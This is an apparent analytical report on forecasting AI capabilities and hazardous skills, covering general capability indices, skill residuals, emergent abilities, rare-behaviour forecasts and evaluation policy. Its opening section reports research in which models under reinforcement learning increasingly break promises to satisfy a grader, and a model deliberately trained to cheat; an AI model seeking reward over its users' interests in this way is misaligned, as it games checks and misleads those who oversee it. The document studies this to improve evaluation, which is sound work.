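| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On questions of coding style, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, but their preferences between the other authorities changed little. A general increase in obedience would not explain this pattern. The method also detected a known case. When researchers trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, the difference on one coding-style choice rose from 33 to 86 points.

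The result is convincing for this training run, but it may not hold for every model. Safety training could reduce the effect in released models, or teach those models to hide it. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking.

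Theory gives some reason to suspect that uniform gains across environments could come from reasoning about the grader rather than from skills specific to each environment. In the mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, an AI can earn reward either way. Practice at reasoning about the grader carries over between environments, so each added environment strengthens the habit. With enough variety, it can become dominant even if it is very rare at first. The model assumes that the habit brings some advantage and transfers at least as well as ordinary skills, and its author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic.

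In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al.) followed this with a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This makes sense because each environment gets a smaller share of the computing, which leaves less practice for the skills it needs.

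### Deep or contingent?

The uneven gains from reinforcement learning are hard to reconcile with the deep explanation, and training that makes some skills worse is even harder to reconcile with it. The contingent explanation does not easily account for skills that nobody paid to develop, such as o3's ability to work out where photographs were taken. Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent explanation because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and Claude did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham also cites developers' spending on specialised training environments, but concedes that they might buy these even if the gains spread very well to other skills.

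Thomson's account is the best of the three because overlapping abilities explain both the spread and its limits. But it is also the easiest to fit to any result. Nobody has a list of the abilities, so we can decide whether two skills overlap after seeing whether they improve together. A fairer test would be to predict from existing benchmark scores which skills will improve when a developer trains one of them, then do the training and check.

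If van der Weij and colleagues are right, a developer who trains a model on hundreds of separate skills will also encourage any general strategy that helps with all of them. The developer's choice to invest in many skills could then produce what looks like a deep general ability, at least in the model's behavior.

Overlapping abilities are probably the most difficult of the three possibilities for safety, because a developer who trains a model only to program better may also make it better at hacking, and the general score may rise too little to show the change. If one ability governed every skill, evaluators could use the general score to anticipate a hazardous skill. If each skill had to be trained separately, a developer could avoid a hazardous one by not training it.

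## Can a departure be forecast before the model is tested?

Forecasters can predict general capability a few months ahead fairly well, and they can often predict that a new model will keep a strength of the developer's earlier models. They can't yet predict a new spike, such as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software. Some apparent spikes come from a steady gain in reliability, which can turn near-certain failure at a long task into likely success.

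### A steady gain that looks sudden

Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If the steps are independent and the model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the task 60% of the time.

| Success per step | Success at the whole task | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 94% |
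| 70% | 3% | 75% |
| 80% | 11% | 32% |
| 90% | 35% | 1% |
| 95% | 60% | Almost 0% |

An evaluator who gives each new model ten attempts at a multi-step task will probably record only failures while success per step rises from 50% to 70%. The next two or three models then seem to acquire the skill suddenly.

A modest gain in general capability can produce such a jump. Under the logistic model, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% takes about 16 points of capability if the slope for a single step is 0.1, and about 7 points if the slope is as steep as ARC-AGI's. At the recent pace of progress, gains of that size take between six months and a little over a year.

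A jump from a score of zero on a test is not a departure from the general factor if other models of the same general capability make the same jump. It is still hard to forecast, because nobody can estimate a test's difficulty and slope while every model scores zero on it.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to what they called emergent abilities. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then improved quickly. This raised a safety concern because a dangerous skill might appear in the same way, without any sign of it in smaller models.

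Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came from the scoring. If a model has to produce a long number exactly, it gets no credit for getting nine out of ten digits right. The probability it assigns to the correct answer may have been rising smoothly.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point to a shortage of models as another cause of apparent jumps. With only five models spread over a wide range of sizes, a smooth but steep curve looks like a jump. When they plotted many more models on tasks from Wei and colleagues' list, the curves were smooth.

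But better scoring does not always remove the jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues scored models by the probability of the correct answer on two well-known benchmarks, and improvement still began abruptly. They also note that the outcome people care about may be all-or-nothing.

Many hazards are like this. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten has usually not taken over the network, so the danger can rise suddenly even if the underlying ability rises smoothly. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, evaluators who record partial progress may get some warning. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had completed most of the steps of The Last Ones before Mythos Preview completed them all.

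### More tokens for the same model

A model can also gain a skill without further training if someone lets it work longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under this limit. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too.

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, 40 times as many, and thinks results would probably keep improving with more. Recent models benefit most from larger token budgets. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes AISI's chart of progress on The Last Ones, in which GPT-4o stops improving early, while Mythos Preview and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 improve rapidly after the first million tokens.

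This is a problem for anyone who extrapolates a trend from tests with a small token budget. Suppose a larger budget adds 3 points of capability to last year's model and 10 points to this year's. The small-budget trend then misses 7 points of the year's improvement for users who can pay for the larger budget. A forecast therefore needs to state the token budget as well as the date, and the budget should be one that a serious attacker could afford.

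A known model can also improve without more tokens, as when AISI got better results from Mythos with a newer checkpoint it had received from Anthropic. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* misleadingly reported that Mythos was "already improving on its own". But the practical problem is similar, since a forecast for the next release can go out of date before that release.

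### Extending the general trend

The simplest forecast extrapolates the general index and then converts the result into a predicted level of a particular skill. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of the models that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) when they came out. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the line has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

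To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and allows for the scatter of models around the line. For early December 2026, it forecasts that the next leading model will score about 169, with a 90% interval from 165 to 175. The newest model used in the fit was Claude Fable 5, from June. The line's value for the start of October was 166, and Mantell and Stewart reported two models at 166 and two slightly above it at that time, so the forecast did well over those few months.

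Extending the earlier trend would have done badly when the trend changed. Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models, extended to August 2025, reaches about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month. The 12-point miss equals about ten months of progress at the new rate. Ho and colleagues ran a similar test from September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. They say this was the worst possible date to choose, and describe their forecast as only slightly too low. The two tests use different sets of models, so the size of the miss probably depends a lot on where the line starts.

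Ho and colleagues then converted general capability into a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified predicted time horizons worse than guessing the average. Extending the general trend to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, but the 95% interval ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

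The same conversion works for a hazardous skill if enough models have taken a test of it. For example, on a hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, the December forecast of 169 implies a score of about 47%, and the interval from 165 to 175 implies a range from 38% to 62%.

This forecasts only the general part, because it assumes a residual of zero. If the next model had a residual of 6 points, roughly the size of Mythos Preview's, its score would be 62% instead of 47%. An unforeseen spike of that size would put the score as high as the most optimistic general forecast does.

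Forecasts of performance on very hard tests may also be too low. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Many tests of hazardous skills are both new and hard, so this error would lead forecasters to expect those skills later than they will arrive.

### Using several skills

An observational scaling law replaces the single general score with a short profile of skills. Ruan and colleagues took ordinary benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families and reduced them to three principal components, which explained about 97% of the variance. These roughly correspond to general ability, reasoning and programming. They then fitted a logistic curve from the components to the skill they wanted to predict:

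predicted score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + constant)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the components, and each β measures how much the skill depends on that component.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted curves on 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, its predictions had much lower squared error than predictions from training compute. In another test, it closely predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from much weaker models. The paper published its formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up on 20 models released over the following months.

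This method can forecast part of a residual. In Ruan and colleagues' results, success as an agent depended heavily on programming, so a model with unusually strong programming gets a higher forecast than its general score alone would give it. A similar formula for exploiting software might have predicted some of Mythos Preview's lead in cybersecurity from its strength in software engineering, but probably not all of it, because its lead in software engineering was less than half as large.

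Three components may not be the best choice. Kearns argues that principal components can fit the benchmarks at hand too closely, because they explain as much of the variation in those benchmarks as possible. Kearns's alternative first uses model size to predict several correlated capabilities, then treats each score as a capability plus measurement error. It predicted benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an observational scaling law did.

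Instead of using a fixed formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to continue a model's accuracy curve from the model's past accuracy on the task and how well it predicts individual tokens of text. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws. The added flexibility helps because some skills level off or get worse as models grow, which a curve that can only rise will miss. But the method needs earlier scores on the skill, so it can't forecast a hazard nobody has started to measure.

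Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, make the developer's habits part of the forecast. They describe each model by four skills, roughly mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning:

skills of a model = profile of its family + effect of its size and training data

The family profile is a set of four numbers estimated from its other models. If the smaller models are better at mathematics than their size and data imply, the forecast for the larger one will include the same strength. Skills also respond differently to scale, since mathematics depended more on the amount of training data and common sense more on the number of parameters.

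Cai and colleagues fitted this to 285 open models from 170 families, then predicted the scores of larger models from families whose smaller members they had included. Nearly all the actual scores fell inside the 95% intervals. Most intervals were narrow, but they were wide for graduate-level science questions and for a test of reasoning about stories, where scores did not rise cleanly with size.

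This is the best formal method here for forecasting a residual, but it assumes that a model family keeps the same profile of abilities. Cai and colleagues treat a fine-tuned model as a new family because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. In their study, the conversational versions of one model were much better at following instructions than the originals and about the same at everything else. A developer that changes its post-training could therefore produce a new spike that could not be predicted from the earlier models' results.

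### Bringing a skill out early

If a skill has not appeared in ordinary models, developers can try to bring it out by fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a task makes weaker models start to improve on it, and that more fine-tuning data moves the starting point to weaker models still. They describe the start with a simple formula:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, which is lower for models that predict text better. B is the score without the skill, A is how quickly the score rises, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Snell and colleagues measured how E changed with the amount of fine-tuning data, then extrapolated to the case where the model sees only a few examples in its prompt.

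They tested this on four standard benchmarks with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted starting points were within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the true ones. In some cases, the method worked with models trained on a quarter of the compute needed for the skill to appear. According to Kearns, the compute used to train language models has grown tenfold about every 1.2 years since 2017. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes roughly nine months, so the method would give about that much warning in those cases.

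This method forecasts the skill directly, including any residual that comes from pretraining. It needs a series of checkpoints, which few outsiders have for the leading models, and it does not cover changes in post-training. The forecaster also has to train small models to be better at the hazardous skill, and those models then need to be protected too.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for an even earlier sign inside the model, training small models on an artificial language and trying to predict when they would learn to continue a repeated sequence. A simpler internal mechanism, which attends to the previous token, formed first. It gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run, and in all 15 test runs the ability appeared within the predicted interval.

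The sign could give false alarms. When Howe changed the language so that the simpler mechanism was useful by itself, the mechanism formed in all ten models that could not acquire the target skill. Also requiring an early change in behaviour removed these false alarms. The experiment shows that a forecast of this kind is possible in principle, but the skill was simple and researchers already knew its precursor. To forecast the ability to exploit software, a developer would first have to find such a precursor, and then check it on models that never learn that skill.

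### Rare behaviour in an existing model

Some forecasts concern how often a model will do something, rather than what the next model will be able to do. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from a large number of users by testing far fewer queries. A model may comply with a harmful request only once in a thousand answers, but among many different requests, it will comply with a few at much higher rates.

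For each query, the method estimates the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then extends the pattern in the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. In this pattern, −ln p for the query with the highest p shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 0.1%, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of 1%. The values of −ln p are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries reduces the value by a third. The method predicts a value of about 2.05 for the worst query in 100,000, or a probability of 13%. A developer who had tested only a thousand queries would have good reason to fix the problem before release.

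Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. When they forecast the risk from the single worst query, over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on average behaviour, so it is the safer of the two.

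These forecasts apply to one model and one kind of query. They don't predict the next model's general capability or its residual, and they fail if real users ask different things than the testers did. They are most useful for propensities, where a low rate can still mean many incidents once millions of people use a model.

### The developer's record and training focus

A forecaster without access to checkpoints can still use the residuals of the developer's earlier models. Most generations of Claude have been better at software engineering than their general capability predicts, so it is sensible to forecast that the next one will be too. Extending the general trend would not predict this residual.

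Each developer has released too few leading models for past residuals to give a precise forecast. Suppose the last four had residuals of 1, 3, 2 and 6 points in hacking. The average of 3 is a reasonable forecast for the next model, but the 90% interval runs from about −3 to 9, so the residual may not even be positive. This method also has no established error rate, because nobody has a long series of such forecasts to check.

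Knowing what the developer trained the model to do could narrow the interval. Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills was a good reason to expect a lower residual, but outsiders learned of it only when the model came out. Training focus is less informative about skills that share components. A forecaster who knew Anthropic's training aims for Mythos Preview might have expected a strength in programming and perhaps a smaller one in exploits, but the strength in exploits seems to have been larger.

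The right warning signs also differ between hazards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) says this of biology and cybersecurity, and recommends looking for the specific skills that predict each kind of harm. A model's programming performance may predict its hacking ability well, but it would be a poor predictor of how much the model helps someone in a laboratory.

| Forecast | Main input | What it covers |
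|---|---|---|
| General trend | Past general scores | General part only |
| Observational scaling law | Scores on ordinary benchmarks | General part, and residuals linked to other measured skills |
| Family profile | Smaller models in the same family | General part, and residuals the family already has |
| Early fine-tuning | Weaker checkpoints and training data for the skill | The start of the skill itself, if pretraining stays similar |
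| Internal precursor | Measurements during a training run | The timing of one skill, so far in small models |
| Rare-behaviour forecast | Many answers from one existing model | How often that model does something |
| Developer's record | Past residuals and training aims | The residual only, with wide uncertainty |

### Two kinds of error in cybersecurity

On the capability scale, the error in a forecast of one skill is the sum of the error in forecasting general capability and the error in forecasting the residual. Either error can mean that a hazardous skill arrives earlier than forecast, but the two need different corrections, so separating them is useful.

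In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI presents these trends as descriptions of the past, not predictions, but any forecast that extends them depends heavily on which rate it uses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability. A year of progress would raise that to 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

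Most of this revision seems to concern the general pace. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, five points on the ECI corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so at 14 points a year we would expect a doubling every 4.3 months. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months over the same period. The February estimate for cybersecurity is slightly slower than both. The two comparisons are not fully independent, because the conversion also uses METR's time horizons, but neither suggests that hacking was improving unusually fast before Mythos Preview.

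Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the 4.7-month trend as well. AISI couldn't say by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. One badly chosen data point in the earlier trend does not explain the surprise, because leaving out any one model still gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

The Cyber ECI can be used to divide the error roughly between general capability and the residual. The residual accounts for 5 or 6 months of Mythos Preview's 7-month lead. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead in cybersecurity but about a month behind in general capability, with a general score of 158.7 when Epoch AI's trend line was at 160.1. All of its cyber lead would then come from the residual. Its general score is uncertain enough that it may not have been behind, but a better forecast of general capability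 would not have prevented either surprise.

We can't divide AISI's later error about the Zero Energy network in the same way until models from other developers have tried it.

Changes in testing can look like either kind of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) reports that scales sometimes differ between versions of a benchmark, that testing procedures change, and that many observations come from a few sources. AISI's fixed token limit avoids part of this problem but understates what the models can do. Since several forecasts may depend on the same few datasets, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

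### Experts too slow and too fast in biology

Experts have also made large errors, and not always in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median answer was after 2030, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched that team by April 2025.

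The forecast was off by more than five years for a capability that these experts considered important. Their median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level.

The survey results alone can't show whether the experts expected slower general progress or expected virology to lag behind other skills. But o3 was not exceptional for its time, since its ECI score of 147 was only slightly above the trend for its release date. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* adds that models had begun to surpass experts about a year before its test. Beating individual experts is easier than matching the best team, but these earlier results suggest that the respondents were partly wrong about what existing models could do, which a perfect forecast of general progress would not have corrected.

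Experts made the opposite mistake about practical help. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before anyone knew them, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models |
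|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The overall forecast for novices with models was about five times too high. Part of the error came from overestimating the novices, since the forecast for the internet-only group was nearly twice the actual figure. The rest came from overestimating the models, which respondents expected to more than double the success rate.

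Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, came closest to the actual success rates. Parry and colleagues suggest that skill at forecasting may matter more than knowledge of the subject. But the virologists' two median forecasts imply that models would multiply success by 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a factor of 2. The virologists were thus less accurate about novices' success in a laboratory but more accurate about the effect of AI. The groups were small, so neither comparison is strong evidence that one kind of expert is better.

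General progress can't explain the errors in the trial forecasts, because respondents were predicting what models of that time could do. They had to judge a particular skill: how much knowledge on a screen would help someone do physical work. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These increases are modest given how much general capability has risen, and a new trial could show whether the respondents have overcorrected.

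Future surveys could separate the two errors by asking forecasters when general capability will reach a certain ECI score and how well a model with that score will do at the hazardous skill. A forecaster was wrong about the pace if a model reaches the score earlier than predicted, and about the residual if a model reaches it on time but is far better at the skill than predicted.

Better forecasts of the general pace would only modestly narrow the forecast for a hazardous skill. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the general score in December 2026 is about 10 points wide. If the skill's residuals have a standard deviation of 4 points and are independent of the error in the general forecast, the 90% interval for the skill is about 16 points wide. It would still be 13 points wide if the forecaster knew the general score exactly.

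## How should evaluators watch for hazardous skills that exceed the forecast?

Evaluators should run cheap automated hazard tests on every model, however low its general score. They should use general capability only to decide which models also need slow, expensive tests with people. A low general score makes a hazardous skill less likely, but the risk can still be considerable for a model that is close to the danger level or had unusual training.

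### Can a low general score excuse a model from testing?

Suppose scores on a hazard test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models. A new model's general capability predicts a score 20 points below the level its developer considers dangerous, so the model crosses that level only if it scores more than 20 points above the prediction.

If the general factor explains 80% of the variance, the residuals have a standard deviation of √0.2 × 20, or 8.9 points. The threshold is then 2.2 standard deviations above the forecast, and a normally distributed residual exceeds it 1.3% of the time. If the general factor explains 50%, the residuals have a standard deviation of 14.1 points, and the chance rises to 7.9%.

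| Predicted score is below the threshold by | Factor explains 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.7% | 13% | 24% |
| 20 points | 0.1% | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| 40 points | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 0.2% |

The 50% column is often the most realistic for a new model, because the general factor explains less of the variation among models released around the same time. The risk also grows with the number of tests skipped. If an evaluator skips ten tests with independent residuals, the chance of missing at least one dangerous model is 12% at the lower rate and 56% at the higher one.

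Even these figures are too low if some of the models had unusual training, because the calculation treats each model as a random draw from ordinary ones. Suppose extra training on security work raises a model's hacking score by 20 points and leaves its general score unchanged. Its expected hacking score is then exactly at the threshold, so it has a 50% chance of crossing. If one skipped model in 20 had such training, the average risk would rise from 1.3% to 3.7%, and about two-thirds of the skipped models above the threshold would be ones with the extra training.

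Running hazard tests only on models with high general scores also makes the policy's errors hard to discover, because evaluators don't collect the data that would reveal a dangerous model with a low score.

### When general capability is good enough

The best argument for relying on general capability is that testing hazardous skills directly is slow. The laboratory trial with 153 novices lasted eight weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, so a trial of that length started when Opus 4.7 came out would not have finished before its successor was released. A single hazard test is also noisier than a general score, which averages many benchmarks, so it will produce more false alarms.

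This argument is much weaker for automated tests. Suppose a set of them costs $50,000 and would reveal a dangerous skill in time to prevent the harm. At a risk of 1.3%, the tests are worth running if the harm would exceed about $4 million. At 7.9%, that threshold falls to about $640,000. Any skill that counts as a hazardous capability could do more damage than that. For a $5 million trial with human participants, the thresholds are about $400 million and $64 million, so it is reasonable to save the trial for the models most likely to be dangerous.

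Some automated tests cost far less than $50,000. At the median cost of $168 per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs on the Zero Energy network would cost about $2,000. Most of the expense was in building the network, which evaluators can reuse for other models.

A developer can also assume that a model is dangerous and apply safeguards without waiting for proof. Anthropic does this for the lower of its two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, which covers help to people with basic technical training. The exact test score then matters less, provided the safeguards work and no one can use the model without them. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

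### What triggers a full evaluation?

AI companies define their danger thresholds in terms of hazardous skills. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the cyber thresholds of the Forum's members, which are leading AI developers. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Amazon's threshold is enabling a moderately skilled attacker to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. A model whose cyber skills exceed what its general capability predicts could cross either threshold, but evaluators would have to test it to find out, and general capability often determines which models get the full tests.

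The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might first use training compute to decide which models to consider, then compare those models with a reference model to look for a material change in "general capability relevant to the risk domain". A small model with specialised training, such as OpenAI's protein model GPT-4b micro, could fall below the compute threshold and never reach the second step. The Forum notes that more compute does not always mean more risk.

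Anthropic's rule also depends on a comparison with earlier models. The Opus 4.8 system card (May 2026) quotes the company's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring Anthropic to publish a risk analysis if a new model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If "capable" refers to general capability, a model with a middling general score and one unusually strong dangerous skill would not trigger the requirement. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect six weeks after the card and includes a section on outside review of the company's risk reports.

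The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a more precise rule. A developer that signs the Code can skip independent outside evaluation of a model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks were acceptable. The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. It must also create no new risk scenarios and have no known differences from the reference model that would foreseeably increase the risk.

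This rule is better than one based on a general score because a spike in hacking skill should show up on a hacking benchmark. Its weakness is saturation. If both models score 98% on a lightweight test, they satisfy the rule even if one is far more skilled.

Company frameworks often leave it unclear what a developer will do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, so a spike in a skill outside the usual categories could easily go unnoticed.

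### The argument from not advancing the frontier

The Opus 4.8 system card shows how a developer uses such a comparison. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 was less capable than Claude Mythos Preview, which had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel chemical and biological weapons, in the full set of tests. Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests on Opus 4.8 in this field, without expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) or trials with human participants.

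Mythos Preview did better on most of the automated tests, but not all:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| DNA-screening test, successes out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Ranking all RNA sequences by function | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Ranking only the top 5% | −0.029 | 0.214 |

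Anthropic had an explanation for each exception. It attributed Mythos Preview's zero on the DNA-screening test mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. On the RNA task, it argued that only the ranking of the best sequences matters in practice, because those are the ones a laboratory would make. It added a measure of this ranking, and Opus 4.8 did much worse on it.

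Both explanations are plausible, but an analyst who looks for errors mainly in surprising results, and adds a new measure after seeing them, will tend to confirm the expected ranking. Because the grading was faulty, Mythos Preview's score on the screening test also can't serve as an upper limit for Opus 4.8. A rerun with a corrected script would have been more convincing than an explanation, though Anthropic says it does not rely on this test for threshold decisions.

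There was less evidence on chemistry. Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming with Opus 4.8 and inferred the limits of its chemical risk from the biology tests and one test of organic chemistry. The argument about automating AI research relied mostly on general capability. Anthropic placed Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on its own version of the ECI. It carried over its earlier conclusions without a new staff survey, but added examples of the model's failures in everyday research.

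Anthropic's conclusion about biology is probably right, because results on most of the hazard tests match the general ranking. But the card supports running cheap hazard tests on every model more than it supports skipping them, because evaluators would not have found either exception from the general score alone.

Even a correct comparison doesn't show that a release is safe. Only a limited set of partners could use Mythos Preview, while Opus 4.8 went to the general public. A model that is slightly weaker than a restricted one can still do more harm if far more people can use it, so Anthropic's safeguards have to offset the risk added by wider access.

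### A standing set of tests, with harder ones in reserve

Evaluators should start by running the same automated tests on every model, including small, cheap and specialised ones. Keeping the tests unchanged makes the results comparable over time. Using several tests for each hazard also makes it easier to apply the criteria for a spike, because one faulty grader can't determine the result.

Evaluators will need to replace these tests as models saturate them. Anthropic no longer reports results on many of its automated AI research tasks, because recent models have passed the highest human scores. If a test is useful while scores are between 5% and 95%, then under the logistic formula it covers a range of about 5.9 divided by its slope. At 14 scale points a year, models would cross that range in about four years if the slope is 0.1 (59 points), but in about 17 months if it is 0.3 (20 points).

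Tests that count only complete attacks are often steep, so they can go out of date quickly. At a slope of 0.3, the best models take about eight months to go from 50% to 95%. AISI and SpecterOps needed five months to build Zero Energy, so starting a replacement when the best model reaches 50% would leave about three months to spare. A spike of 6 points, roughly the size of Mythos Preview's, would shorten the eight months by five, and the replacement would arrive too late. A safer rule is to always have one finished test on which the best current model scores below about 20%.

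Reserve tests should stay unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers in training. For example, Dyno Therapeutics, the biotechnology company that made the RNA task, has not published the sequences. Dyno has also given the task to 57 skilled people since 2018, and their results help evaluators interpret a model's score even before many models have taken the test.

### Earlier versions, later versions and larger budgets

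Evaluators who test only the finished model can discover a hazardous skill too late. Anthropic generally tests several checkpoints during training and considers the trend between them as well as the release candidates' scores. The gap between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview shows why this is useful. Comparisons between checkpoints are also unusually reliable, because a faulty question or an odd scaffold affects both versions similarly.

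A model can also do harm before release, while its developer uses it internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Developers should therefore run the standing tests before they give a new checkpoint wide internal access, and again after each major stage of training.

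Evaluators should test a model again if it is fine-tuned after release. A company that adapts its own model for security work, for example, should treat the result as a new model, even if its general score has not changed. For an open-weight model, evaluators should do some of the fine-tuning themselves before release, because attackers can do it afterwards and the developer can't recall the weights.

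Evaluators should set a token budget large enough to show where improvement stops. In the RNA task, models had one million tokens and two hours of tool use. When Anthropic gave them two million tokens, 24 hours and eight reports from earlier attempts, both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better. The reports may have helped more than the extra tokens, so the result doesn't show how much the larger budget helped.

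An evaluator can test each model at two budgets, one ten times the other. If the scores are about the same, the smaller budget is probably enough. If the larger budget gives a clearly higher score, that score is only a lower limit on what a determined user could achieve.

### A chart of residuals with alarm limits

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Evaluators could use them to plot each model's residual for each hazard and investigate any residual that exceeds a fixed limit.

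A lower limit catches more real spikes but also raises more false alarms. Suppose measurement error gives each residual a standard deviation of 4 scale points, and evaluators check ten models a year for six hazards each. The table shows how many false alarms to expect if none of the models has a real departure, and how often the chart would catch a real spike of 8 points.

| Alarm limit | False alarms a year | Chance of catching an 8-point spike |
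|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 9.5 | 84% |
| 6 points | 4.0 | 69% |
| 8 points | 1.4 | 50% |
| 12 points | 0.1 | 16% |

The strict limit of 12 points, which is three standard deviations and common in factories, would miss most spikes of this size. Evaluators would do better to use new tasks to retest every residual above 4 points, and raise the alarm only when the second residual also exceeds 4. They can then expect 1.5 false alarms a year and will catch 71% of the spikes. A single test with a limit of 8 points gives almost as many false alarms but catches only half the spikes. Retesting does add nine or ten unnecessary tests a year, which is manageable if the tests are automated.

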